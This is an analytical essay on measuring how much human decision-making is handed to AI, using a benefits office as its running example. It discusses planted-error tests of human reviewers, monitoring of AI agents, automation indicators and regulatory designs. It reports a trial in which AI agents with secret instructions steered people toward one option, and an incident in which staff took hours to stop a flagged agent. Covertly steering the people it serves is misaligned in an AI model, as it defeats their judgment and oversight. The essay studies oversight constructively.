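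The study provides little evidence about institutions, partly because privacy rules limited it to single consumer chats. Such chats never show software deciding a benefits claim or a caseworker signing ninety files a day. The definition also deliberately excludes institutions. A person counts as empowered if she sees her situation accurately, judges by her own values and acts on them, even if her actions have no effect. A claimant who understands her rights and writes her own appeal would score well, although no one at the office could change the decision.

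### Testing the people who approve

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, study institutions directly, but only a few. They use "handoff" to mean AI companies passing their own research to AI agents, first the work, then the checking, and finally the decisions.

Much of the checking has shifted from people to software. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff review about 50. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. Decision-making has shifted much less. The report's summary warns that companies increasingly hand off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the evidence in the body shows a milder change, with senior staff still making the final decisions to launch a training run or release a model.

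Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose three things about such decisions:

- which ones they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents;
- how often the people responsible reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents;
- every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

The second disclosure matters most, because a person can approve a decision without having made it. In a trial the report cites, participants' AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it unprompted, but it is high enough to make a person's signature weak evidence that they made the decision.

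Planted tests have a good record in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the assessors already know. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a thorough test of its human reviewers by November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers pay more attention when they suspect a test.

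The method would transfer easily to the benefits office. An inspector could submit 400 fictitious claims with wrong recommendations attached. If caseworkers caught 80 percent of them, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points either way. At the earlier assumption of €180 for a caseworker who reads nine files a day, the reading would cost €8,000. With only 20 planted claims, the margin would be about 18 points, so a small office could hardly tell a good result from a mediocre one.

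Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to stop a problem. In one incident, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to end the run. An office that pays benefits automatically could similarly count the wrong payments or refusals between the first sign of a fault and when somebody stops the software.

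### Compute beside other indicators

Chan and colleagues list fourteen indicators of how far AI companies have automated their research. One, mentioned earlier, is how a company divides its computation. A larger share for the company's own AI agents could indicate automation, but it could also result from more efficient training or weak customer demand. Chan and colleagues stress that no single indicator is reliable and recommend reading several together.

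Three of the other measures come closer to measuring delegated authority. After each major decision, staff would record in a survey whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged. Companies would list what AI systems may do without approval. They would also track the number of defects found in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people had checked it. If AI's part in important decisions and the number of defects both rose, the combination would be worrying in a way that neither increase would be alone.

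A fourth indicator, compute costs as a percentage of all research spending, can mislead because it depends on prices. Suppose a company spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else. If the price of compute doubles, the share rises from 60 to 75 percent without any researcher's job changing. In the benefits office, a similar measure would understate AI's role. Five caseworkers at €180 a day cost about €198,000 over 220 working days. If running the software cost €6,000, AI would account for 3 percent of the total, although it made nearly all the decisions.

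Staff numbers can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may make the remaining human tasks more valuable for a while, so a company could hire more researchers shortly before it stopped needing them. Many of the indicators show automation only after it has happened. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and could understate automation if they feared government intervention.

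### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts compared 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

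Loss of human agency ranked outside the top five for both severity and overall concern. Even so, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

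The ranking understates concern about gradual disempowerment because the survey split it across several categories. Concentration of power was in the top five on both lists. Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. A five-year horizon also captures cyberattacks better than a process that might take decades. One expert named loss of agency as a top concern because people might neglect it during the only years when they could still prevent the worst outcomes.

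The probabilities deserve caution. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher odds to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey.

The experts held developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies most responsible for nearly all the risks, and assigned little responsibility to the people affected. Their comments on loss of agency varied more. One expert called the user primarily responsible, while another raised the developer's rating because design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. Holding the developer responsible makes more sense when a model can help build a weapon than it does for the benefits office, because the office's managers could have bought the same software and kept their caseworkers.

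### How these measures compare with compute

| Measure | Available | Cost | Ways to game it | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before release | Very low | Distil a larger model | High |
| Labour's share of income | Long after the change | Low, since governments already publish it | Hard for one firm to affect | Low, because no single employer is responsible |
| Ratings of conversations | After use begins | Moderate, with a privacy cost | Train the model to avoid phrases that raise the score | Low |
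| List of reserved decisions | Before a system goes live | Very low | Sign without reading | Moderate |
| Planted errors | After use begins | Moderate | Warn reviewers, or give them a second AI system | Moderate |

Training compute can be measured earlier and with more legal certainty, since a provider can calculate it before training. Caseworkers can be tested only after they have used the system for some months, and a lawyer could dispute nearly every step of the test. The office might argue that the planted errors were unrealistic, or that its software makes no decisions because it only sorts claims into a fast and a slow queue, even if claimants in the slow queue wait a year.

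The list of reserved decisions partly avoids the timing problem, because the law can require an office to write one before it buys anything. But that requirement alone is easy to satisfy, because the list records only who is supposed to decide. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem with permission lists, since exceptions and careless approvals can make daily practice quite different from the written rule.

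### Duties that could follow

Measuring human influence changes nothing unless someone has to act on the results. In their *Position* paper, Goemans and colleagues describe four things besides the model that rules could apply to, including the organisations and AI agents mentioned earlier.

System governance covers the firm that builds software on top of a model. A legislator could require that firm to record each recommendation the software makes, how long a person had the file open, and whether that person changed the recommendation. Goemans and colleagues think the difficult part is identifying which of the many system builders matter. That problem is smaller for delegation, because a law could name the uses it covers, such as benefit claims, without judging how capable each product is.

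Entity governance, meaning rules for whole organisations, can include registration, internal reporting channels and a committee responsible for AI. It could require a ministry to report its results every year and put a named official in charge of them. Goemans and colleagues warn that such duties can turn into paperwork and, if they include licences, can protect large firms from new competitors.

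The main advantage of agent governance here is that software can enforce limits on what an agent does unsupervised. If an agent lacks the credentials to stop a pension, a rushed official cannot let it do so by accident. These controls do not help when an official with the credentials clicks "approve" every time.

Under cloud governance, cloud companies would verify their customers, look for unusual patterns of computation or, in narrow cases, inspect content. Goemans and colleagues see serious legal and commercial obstacles to this. It is also poorly suited to detecting when decisions are delegated to AI, because deciding claims, for example, causes no unusual spike in computation. Cloud companies could still supply usage counts.

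A legislature could also limit delegation in named public functions. Since 2017, Germany has had a general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, that allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. Tax and social benefits have separate, looser rules, so the German limits are weakest for work like that of the benefits office. The rule also doesn't prevent an official from signing whatever the software recommends.

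Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI's autonomy in specific domains but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Such limits reduce the benefits of automation, and the more they reduce them, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits.

### A combined design

A count could determine who must report, and a test of delegation could determine what happens next. The scheme below does not come from any source, and its numbers are only illustrative.

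The law lists certain functions, such as benefits, credit, hiring and policing. Any organisation that uses AI in decisions about more than 10,000 people a year in one of these functions must report, whatever model it uses. Providers that process more than a trillion tokens a day must also name the customers who have told them they use AI for these functions. A regulator can use those names to find organisations that failed to report, but not those that run open-weight models on their own machines.

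Each reporting organisation then accepts a test with planted errors. Let a be the share of decisions that AI makes or recommends, and r the share of planted errors that people catch and correct. The delegation score is

D = a × (1 − r).

A score of 0 means that people catch every error or that the organisation does not use AI for these decisions. A score of 1 means that AI handles every case and nobody corrects it. The benefits office might produce these results:

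| Stage | a | r | D | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises fifty caseworkers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yearly report |
| Five caseworkers sign | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Permission from parliament, and a yearly drill |
| Decisions take effect automatically | 1 | 0 | 1 | Permission from parliament, and a yearly drill |

An office with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 would have to publish the result and give its reviewers more time. The second and third stages get nearly the same score, even though a requirement for a human signature would distinguish between them.

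The drill tests whether the office can still work without the software by having staff decide claims unaided for one week a year. A week's work is about 1,900 claims, which would take 43 caseworkers deciding nine a day each. The five who remain could decide 225. Parliament would then know how much capacity it would have to rebuild. Keeping 43 trained caseworkers in reserve would use up most of the saving from the software, so Parliament might accept a smaller reserve shared among several offices.

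The first weak point is the reporting threshold. A ministry could divide its work among 200 offices with 9,000 claimants each, and 1.8 million people would fall outside the scheme. The law could count all of a ministry's offices together, but private firms could still split their business among subsidiaries.

A second AI system would be harder to deal with. The office could buy one to look for mistakes and pass its findings to the caseworkers, who might then catch 95 percent of the planted errors without forming an opinion of their own. The score would fall to 0.05. The inspector could switch off the second system during the test, but would then be measuring a way of working that the office doesn't use. The formula can't show whether caseworkers who rely on the second system have more influence or less, which is the question about help and displacement that Kulveit and colleagues left open.

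Appeals raise a similar difficulty. If a measure of human influence counts appeals, an automated office with a good appeals service could score higher than one with five exhausted caseworkers. That seems fair to people who know how to appeal, but nobody appeals a payment that is too generous, and many people who are wrongly refused give up.

A high score may also be worth accepting. Suppose the software decides one claim in a thousand wrongly and unaided caseworkers one in twenty. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, that is 100 mistakes against 5,000. A rule that pushed the office back towards human decisions would hurt thousands of claimants to preserve an influence that most of them never noticed. The scheme therefore requires permission for high delegation instead of forbidding it. But a parliament that sees those figures will usually give permission, and two hundred sensible approvals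 could still add up to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, unless somebody reviewed them together.

The design also works only for decisions that have a right answer. An inspector can plant a miscalculated pension, but can't plant an equivalent error in a news feed, a film or a conversation with an AI companion. The scheme could cover much of the state, along with banks and employers, but almost none of culture.
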